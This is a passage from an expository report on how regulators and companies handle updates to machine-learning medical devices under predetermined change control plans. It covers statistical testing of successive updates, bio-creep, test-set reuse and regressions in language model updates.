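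The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose that the original detects 90% of episodes and the margin is two percentage points. The company collects data as its protocol requires, retrains the model and tests it. The new version raises a third fewer false alarms and detects 89% of episodes, and the test is large enough to rule out a true detection rate below 88%. The new version passes, so the company updates the labelling with the new figures, informs users, records the change and releases the new version without sending the FDA a new submission.

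With these figures, the company has released a version that may miss one more episode in every 100 than the original. That could be a good trade if staff respond better to an alarm that is more often right. The FDA agreed to this trade in advance by accepting the margin, so much of the plan's safety depends on how large that margin is.

In the FDA's second scenario, the company retrains the model again, hoping to improve its sensitivity. Sensitivity and false alarms stay the same, but the engineers notice that the model can now predict instability before it begins. This might be more valuable than higher sensitivity, and the company would like to advertise it. To do that, it needs a new submission, because the plan doesn't mention prediction and the protocol has no method for testing it.

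The FDA gives the new claim as its reason, but the retrained version would apparently have failed the plan's test anyway, because it didn't reduce false alarms. The example doesn't address what would have happened if the model had reduced false alarms as planned and nobody had noticed its new ability. The company would have released the model, because a protocol tests only for effects that somebody thought of beforehand.

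### Amending a plan and comparing later devices

The FDA expects that most amendments to a plan will need a new submission, whether they add a change to the list or alter a test. If a company could relax its pass marks without permission, the original review would be worth little. The shorter Special 510(k) may be enough if established methods exist for evaluating the amendment, but a company can't use that route to obtain its first plan. The agency intends to focus on what has changed, and asks for a marked-up copy of the old plan when feasible.

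A plan also belongs to a particular version of a device. FDA officials explained in the webinar that a company that makes a significant change outside its plan has to make a new submission for the modified device and establish the plan again in it.

If a predicate has changed under a plan, section 515C(c) requires the maker of a new device to compare it with the version the FDA cleared or approved, before any changes under the plan. Suppose the FDA clears a mammography program that detects 85 of every 100 cancers, and its maker raises this to 91 under a plan. A competitor that uses this program as its predicate has to compare its product with the version that detected 85.

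Competitors can't use the later version as a predicate, even if it seems better, because the FDA never reviewed its results and it could be worse in some respect that the plan's tests didn't measure. If they could, one company's error might spread to another company's device. The improved version can also serve as a predicate once the FDA has cleared a later submission for it.

### What users learn

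Doctors and patients may rely on a device that changes several times a year, so the FDA recommends that the company state in the labelling that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan. After each change, the company should add a description of it, the device's current performance, and the data supporting it. The company should also tell users how they will learn of further updates, perhaps through a version history.

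The labelling shouldn't describe changes the company hasn't made yet. A doctor who read that the program accepts images from a new scanner, when the installed version does not, could make a dangerous mistake. Planned changes belong in the public summary of the authorisation, along with the tests they must pass and the performance requirements they must meet. Companies may leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so outsiders may learn that a performance requirement exists without learning what it is.

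### Plans in other countries

The FDA, Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator jointly published five guiding principles to keep their approaches aligned, according to MHRA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. A wider group, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, adopted the same five headings in its *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). Under these principles, a plan should be focused and bounded, risk-based, evidence-based and transparent, and it should take account of the device's whole life from design onwards.

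These principles are too general to settle many disputes, since no company would propose a plan without limits or evidence. The forum's more detailed advice, published in August 2026, is more useful. It covers all medical device software, with or without AI, and keeps the FDA's three parts, though it calls the modification protocol a "change plan". The forum wants pass marks to be quantitative, statistically sound, suited to the risk and clinically meaningful. The last condition excludes improvements that are statistically significant but too small to help anyone. The forum also wants companies to keep monitoring the combined effect of their changes after release, as well as predict it in the impact assessment.

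The IMDRF acknowledges that a plan takes time to write and makes the application harder to review, which can delay a product's launch. It suggests that a company worried about delay could leave the plan out of its first application and include one when it first applies to change the device. By then the company will also know more about which changes it needs, although the IMDRF doesn't make this point.

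The document has no legal force, and some countries don't accept plans at all. Those that do may differ on whether a company can make minor amendments to a plan without asking again, or whether versions can differ between hospitals. Countries also have different rules about which software changes need permission. Since a plan covers only those changes, a company that sells the same program in several countries may have to write a different plan for each.

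## What has happened to devices after authorisation

Few AI devices authorised in the United States have a change control plan. Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues searched FDA databases and found 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), a news report on their research letter. The FDA's whole list contained 1,430 AI devices at the end of 2025, so by this count about 3% of them had a plan.

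### Why the counts disagree

Other researchers have found more plans than Dabek's team, which found 43 across all specialties over three years. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers 168 devices from 2024 and reports plans for 28 of them (16.7%), including 15 in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint with data up to April 2026, identifies 34 radiology AI devices with plans, 22 of which the FDA cleared in 2025. The 28 devices from 2024 and the 22 from 2025 already total 50.

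The counts may differ partly because the FDA's records are inconsistent. For nine of the 34 radiology devices, the agency's public database disagreed with the device's own summary, and the preprint's researchers settled these cases by hand. A team that relied on the database could easily get a different total from one that read the summaries. Dabek's team also dates the first plan in its sample to the third quarter of 2023, although the FDA created a device class with "predetermined change control plan" in its name in February 2023, when it authorised a heart ultrasound program. The true share is therefore uncertain, but it is well below a fifth in all of these counts.

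Dabek and colleagues call the low number a missed opportunity and suspect that it is due to barriers nobody has identified yet. One likely barrier is the need to foresee changes, which is often impossible for innovative AI devices, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*. The number is probably also low because the FDA published its final guidance only in December 2024. Some companies may not intend to retrain their models, in which case they lose little by not having a plan.

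### What the public can read

Dabek's team also checked what the public documents disclose about each plan. The documents list the permitted changes for 90% of the plans, and include a modification protocol for 83%, arrangements for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. For about four of the 43 devices, then, outsiders can't find out which changes the FDA has approved in advance.

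The radiology preprint scores each summary's completeness out of eight, and the scores ranged from zero to eight with a mean of five. None of the summaries described continuous monitoring of the device's performance or specified how far performance must fall before the company retrains the model. The confidential plans may well contain such rules, but a hospital that reads only the summary can find out what the company is allowed to change and still not know what would oblige the company to act.

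A summary can also mention every part of a plan and still say very little about it, as an early example shows.

### Caption Health's ultrasound plans

The FDA authorised Caption Guidance in February 2020, almost three years before Congress gave plans a legal basis. This software helps medical staff without ultrasound training take pictures of the heart. It gives instructions for moving the probe and records a clip when the picture is good enough. In the main trial, eight nurses scanned 30 patients each. Cardiologists judged 92.5% to 98.8% of the scans good enough for each of four basic assessments, such as the size of the heart's main pumping chamber.

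The device came with a plan for changing its algorithm. The FDA's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Caption Guidance*, describes the plan in two paragraphs. Caption Health may make "future algorithm improvements" and must put them through bench tests and limited, feasibility-level clinical tests. The company therefore doesn't appear to have needed to repeat the nurse trial for each new version. The summary mentions acceptance criteria but gives no figures.

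Caption Health has since returned to the FDA to change the plan. In September 2020 the agency cleared a revised plan for software that was otherwise identical. According to the copy of the summary at Innolitics, the company must lock every algorithm before release under that plan, and the software may not learn continuously in the field. In January 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared a wider plan, 30 days after receiving the application. Caption Health may now add more views of the heart, support smaller screens such as those on mobile devices, and introduce new kinds of advice, such as how the patient should lie or breathe.

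The new plan also adds two tests. In one, the intended non-expert users try the modified software, and the company compares the results with the original device on clinical measures. The other checks that users can still complete critical tasks after the screen layout changes. The plan therefore allows a wider range of modifications than in 2020, but it also requires better evidence. The public summary still contains no pass marks.

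Caption Health's other plan, from February 2023, is much more informative. It covers a program that estimates *ejection fraction*, the share of the blood in the main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software* lists four kinds of change: training on more data, using additional ultrasound views, implementing the algorithm more efficiently and making it faster. The plan also sets a minimum share of new cases for each test set and limits how often the company may reuse a set. These rules should help keep the test data reliable for longer, but the summary gives neither number.

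One of the pass marks limits the typical difference between the program's estimates and an expert's. The root-mean-square deviation, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors, must be below 9.2 percentage points. In the original test it was 7.21, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.62 to 7.74. A new version with a deviation of 8.5 points could therefore pass this criterion even though it was clearly worse than the original. The FDA describes the published criteria as the key ones, not the only ones, so the full plan may contain a comparison that would prevent this, but the summary doesn't show whether it does.

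### A contouring plan from 2026

Before radiotherapy, clinicians outline the organs on a patient's scan so the beam can avoid them. Contour ProtégéAI+, from GE HealthCare's subsidiary MIM Software, draws these outlines automatically, and a clinician must review them before use. The FDA (2026) cleared a new version on 27 March 2026, along with the product's first plan.

The plan allows five kinds of change. MIM may add models for new parts of the body, add models for a type of scan taken on certain radiotherapy machines, and apply existing models to those scans after retesting the models. It may also retrain existing models on better data or with a network architecture the FDA has already cleared. GE HealthCare (2026) said the plan would let it "iterate more quickly".

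MIM tests each organ's outline in three ways. The first is the *Dice score*, which measures how much the program's outline overlaps with a reference outline. If $A$ and $B$ are the two outlined regions, the score is

$$\frac{2|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|},$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the regions don't touch. A new structure needs a score of 0.5 if it is small, 0.65 if it is medium-sized and 0.8 if it is large. The second test measures the average distance between the two boundaries, which must be under 3 mm. In the third, users rate the outline from one (unusable) to five (usable as it is), and the average must be at least three. A structure that passes any two of the three tests can go into the product.

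The two-out-of-three rule is lenient enough to pass an outline that fails on user ratings. MIM used the same rule for the version that the FDA cleared in March. In that version, the outline of the optic chiasm, where the optic nerves cross, got an average user rating of 2.6, below the pass mark of three. On MIM's scale, two means that an outline needs major edits and three means that it needs minor ones. MIM still included the optic chiasm because its outline passed the two geometric tests. The rule may be reasonable because clinicians can correct a bad outline, but the product's safety then depends on clinicians reviewing the outlines carefully.

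In the geometric tests, MIM must also show that a retrained model is non-inferior to the most recent release. The summary doesn't give the non-inferiority margins for future updates. In the tests for the March clearance, where MIM compared its models with an older contouring method, the margins were 0.1 for the Dice score and 2 mm for the boundary distance. A Dice margin of 0.1 is large for an organ whose pass mark is 0.5.

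### An update tested under a plan

Published results for an update are more useful than a list of permitted changes. Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its maker, IMVARIA, developed a second version under the plan that the FDA had authorised with the first. The new version also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air that the patient can breathe out after a full breath. If any of these is missing, the software uses the original model.

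*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The paper lists IMVARIA among its authors' affiliations. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% (from 34 to 37 of the 83 patients with the disease). Specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly rules out, rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. Neither gain was statistically significant.

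The plan required only that the new version be non-inferior, with a margin of 10 percentage points. The original version found 41% of cases, so a version that truly found 32% would have been within the margin despite finding over a fifth fewer cases. It could also have met the plan's minimums of 30% for sensitivity and 80% for specificity. The actual update did much better than the plan required, so in this case the company's choices protected patients more than the plan's requirements did.

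IMVARIA had also validated the first version on these 300 patients. The comparison was fair because the company tested both versions on the same cases and trained neither on them. But a gain of three patients in a reused test set is weak evidence that the new version is better on other patients, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that their study is not a new independent validation.

### Recalls

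In a *recall*, a company may withdraw a product or correct it, for example with a software patch. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) summarises a study in *JAMA Health Forum* of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3%) were associated with 182 recall events. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delays or loss of function.

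About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. This might mean that companies tested these devices too little before release, but the share also depends on how old the devices in the sample are. If the FDA authorised a device in early 2024, any recall by the end of that year would count as early, so including many new devices raises the share of early recalls.

The study covers AI devices in general and provides almost no evidence about plans, because few of the 950 devices can have had one. The counts of plans and the Fibresolve paper also don't show whether devices updated under a plan do better or worse than devices whose makers file a new submission for each change. Recalls alone couldn't settle this yet. At a recall rate of 6.3%, about three of the 43 devices in Dabek's count would have a recall. If plans doubled the rate, about five would, and chance could easily produce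 a difference that small. Companies with plans may also differ from the rest, since they presumably expect to change their products more often. A good comparison would need the date and test results of each update, which companies mostly keep in their own files.

Evidence about patients' health is scarcer still. According to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, researchers had evaluated only three of 1,357 AI devices for effects on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. This figure too covers AI devices in general, but the lack of evidence limits what any plan can achieve. If nobody knows whether the original device helps patients, showing that an update is about as accurate doesn't establish whether the update helps them.

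### Decline that nobody has to report

Recalls also depend on somebody noticing a problem. *Drift*, a change in measured performance over time, can be too gradual to notice. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI after release, points out that the FDA's adverse event database can't capture gradual decline, because such a decline isn't a reportable event.

If a clinic sees 50 women with cancer a year and the mammography program's detection rate there falls from 88% to 82%, the program will find about 41 of the cancers instead of 44. Chance often shifts the yearly total by two or three, so the staff would have no reason to suspect the software. They would need data on about 250 cancers, or five years of cases, to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a standard statistical test.

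A company that pooled data from 20 such clinics would see 250 cancers in three months. It could notice a fall in the detection rate across all the clinics fairly soon after the missed cancers were found. But if only one clinic had changed, perhaps because it bought a new scanner, the pooled rate would fall by 0.3 percentage points. The company therefore has to look at clinics separately as well as together, and it will still be slow to learn of a change at a single small clinic. The company is usually the only party that could collect enough data, so it matters that public summaries of plans don't describe monitoring.

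### When treatment hides the risk

Even a company with plenty of data can draw the wrong conclusions from it if its device has affected the outcomes. One example is the intensive care software in the FDA's guidance, which its maker plans to retrain to reduce false alarms.

Suppose the software raises an alarm for 1,000 patients with a similar pattern of heart rhythm and blood pressure, and 300 of them would become unstable if nobody acted. Staff respond and prevent 200 of these episodes. The hospital's records now show 1,000 alarms and 100 episodes, so 900 alarms look false. Only 700 were false, because the other 200 led staff to prevent an episode.

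If the company retrains the model on these records, the model learns that this pattern carries a 10% risk when the untreated risk is 30%. In general, let $x$ be the pattern, $p(x)$ the risk if nobody responds to the alarm, and $e$ the share of episodes that staff prevent. The records show a risk of

$$p(x)(1 - e),$$

which here is 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1. The better the staff respond, the more the retrained model underestimates the danger. If it sounds the alarm only when the risk exceeds 20%, it will stay silent for the next 1,000 patients, and 300 of them will become unstable. Those episodes will enter the records too, so a later round of retraining may bring the alarm back.

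Testing the new version on fresh patients from the same hospitals doesn't solve the problem, because staff treated those patients too. In that data, silencing the alarm for this pattern would appear to remove 900 false alarms and miss 100 episodes, but it would actually remove 700 and miss 300. A company could therefore follow its modification protocol exactly, meet its pass marks and still release a more dangerous version.

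Companies can reduce the problem in several ways, but each has a drawback. They could count urgent treatment as an episode, but if staff treated a patient only because of an alarm, that alarm would look correct even if it was unnecessary. Data from hospitals that don't use the software wouldn't be affected by its alarms, but such hospitals may not exist or may have different patients. Companies could include treatment as an input to the model, but the model can't learn the untreated risk if staff treated everyone with the pattern. They could measure that risk by silencing the alarm for a few patients chosen at random, but those patients might then miss treatment they need.

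The severity of the problem depends on the device. A mammography program is less exposed, because a biopsy can confirm that a cancer was there before treatment removes it. Contouring software faces a milder version of the problem. MIM's testing procedure allows the reference outline to be either one that specialists have redrawn and reviewed or the unedited outline from the patient's original treatment plan. If a hospital had drawn the original outline with MIM's software and corrected it only lightly, the next version would be judged against a standard that included some of the software's mistakes.

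## Statistical tests for accepting one update after another

Even with sound test data, a company needs a rule for deciding whether a new version is good enough to release. The modification protocol can set a non-inferiority margin for this, as in the FDA's intensive care example. This works well for a single update, but over ten or twenty updates in a row, the device can become much worse even though every version passed.

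### Testing a single update

Let $\Delta$ be the true difference in performance between a new version and a reference version, and let $\delta$ be the non-inferiority margin. The company wants evidence that $\Delta$ is greater than $-\delta$. It can only estimate the difference from test cases. Call the estimate $d$ and its *standard error*, the typical size of the error due to chance, $SE$. In a *non-inferiority test*, the company computes a lower confidence bound,

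$$L = d - 1.645 \times SE,$$

and accepts the new version if $L > -\delta$. The factor 1.645 sets the error rate at 5%, so a version that is worse by exactly the margin passes about one test in 20.

In the intensive care example, the margin was two percentage points and the new version detected 89% of episodes instead of 90%, so $d$ is −1 point. If the standard error is 0.5 points, $L$ is −1.8 and the version passes. If the company tested fewer patients and the standard error is 1 point, $L$ is −2.6 and the version fails with the same $d$. Because uncertainty counts against the new version, the company has a reason to run a large test. China's rule on retraining, which requires a new review if performance changes by a statistically significant amount, encourages small tests instead.

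### Which version to compare with

If the company compares each new version with the previous one, the margin allows each to be up to two points worse than the last, so sensitivity could fall from 90% to 70% over ten updates. If it compares every version with the original, the minimum acceptable sensitivity stays at 88% however many updates it makes.

A fall to 70% is the worst case, and it is unlikely because a version that is two points worse rarely passes. But with a standard error of 0.5 points, a version that is one point worse passes almost two times in three, and ten such losses would bring sensitivity down to 80%. Statisticians call this gradual decline *bio-creep*. The term comes from drug research, where the same thing can happen if each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the one before.

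The original version of a device is a poor reference once updates have improved it. If updates have raised sensitivity to 95%, a company that compares new versions only with the original could still release one with 88% sensitivity. The FDA asks companies to compare each new version with both the original and the latest version, which would prevent such a sudden drop. But if each comparison allows a 2-point drop, sensitivity could still fall gradually from 95% to 93%, 91% and then 89%. To prevent that, the company has to compare each new version with the best one so far, which would keep sensitivity from falling below 93%. If one version has the best sensitivity and another raises the fewest false alarms, the company should compare new versions with both.

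### Errors over many tests

Even with the right reference, each test has some chance of passing a version that it should reject. If a company tests 20 versions that are all worse by exactly the margin, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%.$$

The chance of accepting a bad version is lower if most versions are good. But software companies can easily produce new versions, so they can run many tests.

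The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted error among the tests. With 20 tests, the company runs each at 0.25% instead of 5%, which keeps the chance of any false acceptance below 5%. However, good updates are also less likely to pass with the same number of test cases. To give a version that equals the reference an 80% chance of passing, the company needs about twice as many test cases as it would at 5%. It also has to know in advance how many updates it will make.

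### Six approval policies

The FDA's 2019 discussion paper proposed change protocols without saying how they should test a series of updates. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated six possible policies. Four of them are simple:

- Blind approves every update.
- Fixed keeps the first version forever.
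- Reset compares each update with the latest approved version.
- Baseline compares each update with the original.

Reset and Baseline both use tests at the 5% significance level. To pass, a version has to be better than the reference in sensitivity or specificity and no more than five percentage points worse in the other. The requirement to improve is meant to exclude pointless changes, which manufacturers have used to extend patents and to keep changing the product that competitors have to match.

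Requiring an improvement in one measure doesn't prevent bio-creep. Suppose that one update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next lowers specificity by 2.5 points and raises sensitivity by 1.25. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but after both, sensitivity and specificity are each 1.25 points lower. If the pattern continues, each is 6.25 points lower after ten updates.

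The other two policies, BAC and BABR, compare each update with every version approved so far, starting with the oldest. BAC ("bad approval count") also keeps an error budget, which limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 over any window of 15 time steps. Testing each new proposal uses part of the budget, and that part becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. BABR ("bad approval and benchmark ratios") adds to the budget whenever a version proves superior to the previous benchmark. Feng and colleagues chose not to reward approvals alone, because a company could accumulate them by alternating between two equally good models.

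The researchers ran each simulation 50 times. The table gives sensitivity in per cent. For the simulation with declining proposals, this is the sensitivity of the last approved version, and for the others it is the average over the whole period. Specificity followed much the same pattern.

| Policy | Proposals decline (final) | Proposals improve, then fall and rise | Retraining on growing data | Large improvements |
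|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | not reported | 76.2 | 92.2 | 79.0 |
| Reset | 71.5 | 79.1 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| Baseline | 77.9 | 76.6 | 84.5 | 77.9 |
| BAC | 77.8 | 78.7 | 82.5 | 75.3 |
| BABR | 77.7 | 78.7 | 82.5 | 75.7 |
| Fixed | 78.8 | 69.7 | 57.4 | 68.2 |

In the first simulation, the developer proposed the alternating updates described above. Reset approved about nine of them, and sensitivity fell by seven points. In the second, Reset did best. Baseline did badly because the original version was so poor that almost any update beat it, and Baseline approved about 42 updates, good and bad. Each simple policy works for some sequences of updates and fails for others, and a regulator that approves a plan in advance doesn't know which sequence the company will produce.

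BAC and BABR did reasonably well in both, but they delayed good updates. When the developer retrained on growing data, BAC approved about two updates, while Baseline approved 21 and Blind 38. Every policy that allowed updates still ended at about 95%, because later versions improved enough to pass even strict tests. Until then, patients would have had an older version. On average over the period, BAC's sensitivity was almost ten points below Blind's. Reset's was already eight points below, so most of this cost came from testing updates at all, and only 1.5 points came from BAC's stricter rules. With large improvements, BAC averaged about two points less than Reset. (The paper's text reports a final gap of four points between BABR and Reset in that simulation, but its results table gives 80.2% for both.)

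For a device that could harm patients, losing one or two points seems acceptable in exchange for protection against bio-creep, though these are simulations and the loss would differ for real products. BAC also doesn't protect a device forever, because its budget renews and could allow about two bad approvals over 150 steps. Feng and colleagues found no way to control errors indefinitely without refusing many good updates. They suggest that human experts could review the device thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

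All this assumes that patients stay much the same. When the researchers let the ranking of versions change over time, BAC approved updates that looked better only temporarily. It ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for the unchanged first version. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) also notes that such error guarantees hold only if the data distribution stays the same. In the journal version of the bio-creep study, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) advise companies to check whether it does by tracking how all the earlier versions perform on new data. They also exclude software whose predictions affect the outcome, so their results don't directly cover an alarm that prompts staff to treat the patient.

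### Why a test set wears out

In the bio-creep study, the developer tested each version only on data collected after proposing it. Real companies often can't do this. FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*, which describes a joint project with the University of California, San Francisco, acknowledges that collecting a new dataset for every change may be impractical, especially when changes are small or frequent.

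Any test set has accidental patterns. In 1,000 mammograms, cancers might happen to be slightly more common among images from one brand of scanner. A version that has picked up this pattern will score a little too high. The error affects only that version unless the developer builds the next one on it because it scored well. Then the pattern carries over, and later versions can add more such patterns. This can happen even if the developer never sees the test images and doesn't intend to cheat.

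As part of the FDA project, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who learns only whether each version passed. The first version was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer tried 50 changes on the same 100 test cases, and whenever one passed, changed the model further in the same direction. With an ordinary test at the 10% level, at least one worse version passed in 75% of the simulations. The researchers measured performance by *AUC*, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it. By the end, the tests indicated that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

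This developer was deliberately trying to exploit the test set, and 100 cases is a small number. But the developer got only one bit of information from each test, and companies that see their exact scores learn much more.

### Making test data last

One safe approach is to report only "pass" or "fail" and correct for every version that the developer might have proposed. The second version may depend on whether the first passed, so there are two possible second versions, four possible third versions, and so on. Over 15 tests this makes

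$$2^{15} - 1 = 32{,}767$$

possible versions, of which the developer will propose only 15. A Bonferroni correction for all of them is valid but extremely strict.

Feng and colleagues found corrections that let more good updates pass. When a version passes, its share of the permitted error can go to later tests. The test can also account for the similarity between successive versions, since similar versions tend to succeed or fail together. The most effective method asks the developer to specify in advance a hypothetical series of updates, including the data and training procedure. The closer the real updates are to that series, the easier it is for good ones to pass. In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 chances to submit an update, the plain Bonferroni correction approved two updates on average. Passing on unused error raised this to 4.5, accounting for similarity raised it to 5, and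 the advance specification raised it to 5.5. The final AUC was 0.80 with the last method and 0.75 with the plain correction. The methods ranked in the same order when tested on real intensive care records to predict dangerously low blood pressure, but the differences were smaller.

A company with a predetermined change control plan has already described how it will retrain its model, so it may need little extra work to use the last method. A precise plan would then let the company test more updates on the same data, and would also be easier for the regulator to review.

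Another method is the *reusable holdout*. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes an algorithm for it called Thresholdout, which controls the developer's access to the test set. When the developer asks for a score, the algorithm compares the model's training and test scores. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the developer learns almost nothing about the test set. If they differ by more than a threshold, the model has probably overfitted, and the algorithm returns the test score with random noise added. Each of these noisy answers uses part of a fixed budget, and the algorithm stops answering when the budget runs out.

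The main problem with this approach is the amount of data it needs. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of bad hypotheses the approach can handle grows only with the square of the size of the test set. Feng and colleagues consider the required datasets too large for many applications, including much of medicine.

If the developer is considering only a few possible changes, it can test them all beforehand. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes a way to do this for data-analysis software that a language model keeps revising. The developer tests every configuration on a fixed list once, before the first update, with a limit on the total chance of error. The software may then switch only between approved configurations. This could suit a device with a few optional settings, but it can't cover retraining on data that nobody has collected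 yet.

Fresh test data remain the most reliable remedy because the developer can't have adapted to cases that didn't exist yet. Each test still has a 5% error rate, so the developer still needs an error budget. Fresh data also cost money and take time to collect. A compromise is to replace part of the test set for each update, as Caption Health's 2023 plan requires.

### How many test cases a company needs

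A company can save a lot of data by testing both versions on the same items. Most items then give the same result for both, and only the items that change affect the comparison. Let $g$ be the share of items that the old version got wrong and the new one gets right, and $l$ the share that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. With $n$ items, the estimated difference and its standard error are

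$$d = g - l, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{g + l - d^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose there are 1,000 items and 10% of them change. If gains and losses are nearly equal, $d^2$ is negligible and the standard error is $\sqrt{0.1/1000} = 0.01$, or one percentage point. With a margin of two points, the new version passes only if its observed score drops by less than 2 − 1.645 = 0.355 points. If the company had used a separate set of 1,000 items for each version, and both scored 90%, the standard error would be 1.3 points and the new version would fail despite its identical score.

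Even the paired test with 1,000 items is rather weak. A new version that is exactly as good as the old one passes only 64% of the time. To raise this to 90%, the company needs about 2,100 items, or about 8,600 if it also wants to halve the margin to one point. A version that is truly one point worse has a 26% chance of passing the test with 1,000 items. If a developer tries four such versions on separate sets of 1,000 items, there is a 70% chance that at least one passes.

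Evaluators can use the same method for language models. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) points out that if two versions give the same final answer to a question, nobody needs to check whether it is right, because the difference in their scores is zero either way. If the versions disagree on 150 of 1,000 questions, human graders need to grade only those 150. This gives the change in accuracy but not the accuracy itself, so somebody must have graded the old version properly at least once.

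*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses paired results to detect whether developers have damaged a model by making it cheaper to run. If the modification did no harm, each item whose result changed is as likely to be a gain as a loss. With 100 changed items, chance alone would produce 60 or more losses only 2.8% of the time, so 60 losses is fairly good evidence of damage. This *McNemar test* can reveal small declines that a comparison of average scores would miss. But failing to find a decline doesn't show non-inferiority, especially in a small test.

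Both versions also need the same grader. Many evaluators use a language model to grade answers, and that model may change too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) applied an equivalence test, specified in advance, to five version changes in models that score essays, and none passed. In four cases, the models' agreement scores clearly changed. For example, agreement rose when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4, and fell with Sonnet 4.6. If the grader changes between two evaluations, a difference in scores may come from the grader rather than the model being tested.

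### Items lost in an update

In the example with 1,000 items, the average can stay the same while the new version fails on 50 items that the old one got right. Researchers call these losses *negative flips*, but they don't all calculate the rate the same way. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a study of image classifiers, divides the number of negative flips by the total number of items. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides it by the number of items the old model got right. If the old version got 800 of the 1,000 items right, 50 negative flips give a rate of 5% by the first definition and 6.25% by the second.

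Updates to language models commonly change their results on individual test items. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) asked models of seven to eight billion parameters the same questions several times, to separate real changes from random variation. A minor update to a Llama model reliably changed the results on 21% of the items, and a new generation of Qwen changed them on 28%. Accuracy rose both times, but the increase was the net result of many gains and losses. Asking each question only once missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed. These models are small by current standards, so the rates may differ for the largest ones.

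An update can change many of a model's individual answers while barely changing its average score. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) when the new model was only slightly better overall. It also trained adapters, small additions to a model, that reduced negative flips while keeping most of the gain in accuracy. Developers who measure negative flips can therefore limit them.

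Retesting only the items that the old version failed, and assuming that the new version still gets the rest right, can save money but overstate the new version's score, because it counts every gain and no losses. *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (2025) used this method for five model updates and overstated the new models' scores by 1.7 to 4.5 percentage points. Skipping items on which both versions gave the same answer is safe, but identifying them requires running the new version on every item.

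The harm from lost items depends on how people use the system. If each user asks unrelated questions, an update that gains 50 items and loses 50 may leave most users about as well off. But a hospital that relies on a model for one task, and has checked that it does this task well, could be worse off if the lost items come from that task. The losses may also fall mainly on one group of patients.

Testing each important task or group separately can reveal this, but it makes good updates harder to approve. Suppose a version has to pass ten independent tests. A version as good as the one it is compared with might have a 90% chance of passing each test, but it would have only a 35% chance of passing all ten. The company can use larger tests or wider margins for the groups, or accept that it will reject many good updates. It makes sense to reserve the strictest tests for tasks and groups where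 an error does the most harm.

### Failures too rare to see

A margin of two percentage points is too wide for rare failures. If the old version gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations, a version that does so 200 times as often is still within the margin. The company needs to set a separate limit on the rate of such failures, and a test that finds none is weaker evidence of a low rate than one might expect.

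Suppose a tester runs $n$ independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a tester sees no failures in 3,000 trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 failures a day in a service that handles a million conversations a day. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 if one trial fails.

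The calculation assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of real ones. Someone trying to make a model fail will look for inputs that cause failures, so even 30,000 trials with ordinary users and no failures provide little evidence of how often that person will succeed.

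## Unannounced changes to general-purpose models and how outsiders detect them

A company that tests an update under a change control plan has both versions of its model and knows when it made the new one. People who rely on another company's general-purpose model often have only a name, such as GPT-5.2, and the developer decides which system handles requests sent to that name. If the developer changes the system without telling anyone, users can detect the change only from the answers they get.

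### What can change behind one name

The weights are the most obvious part of a model that can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year of its launch. Each update involved new training, but users saw the name "GPT-4o" throughout.

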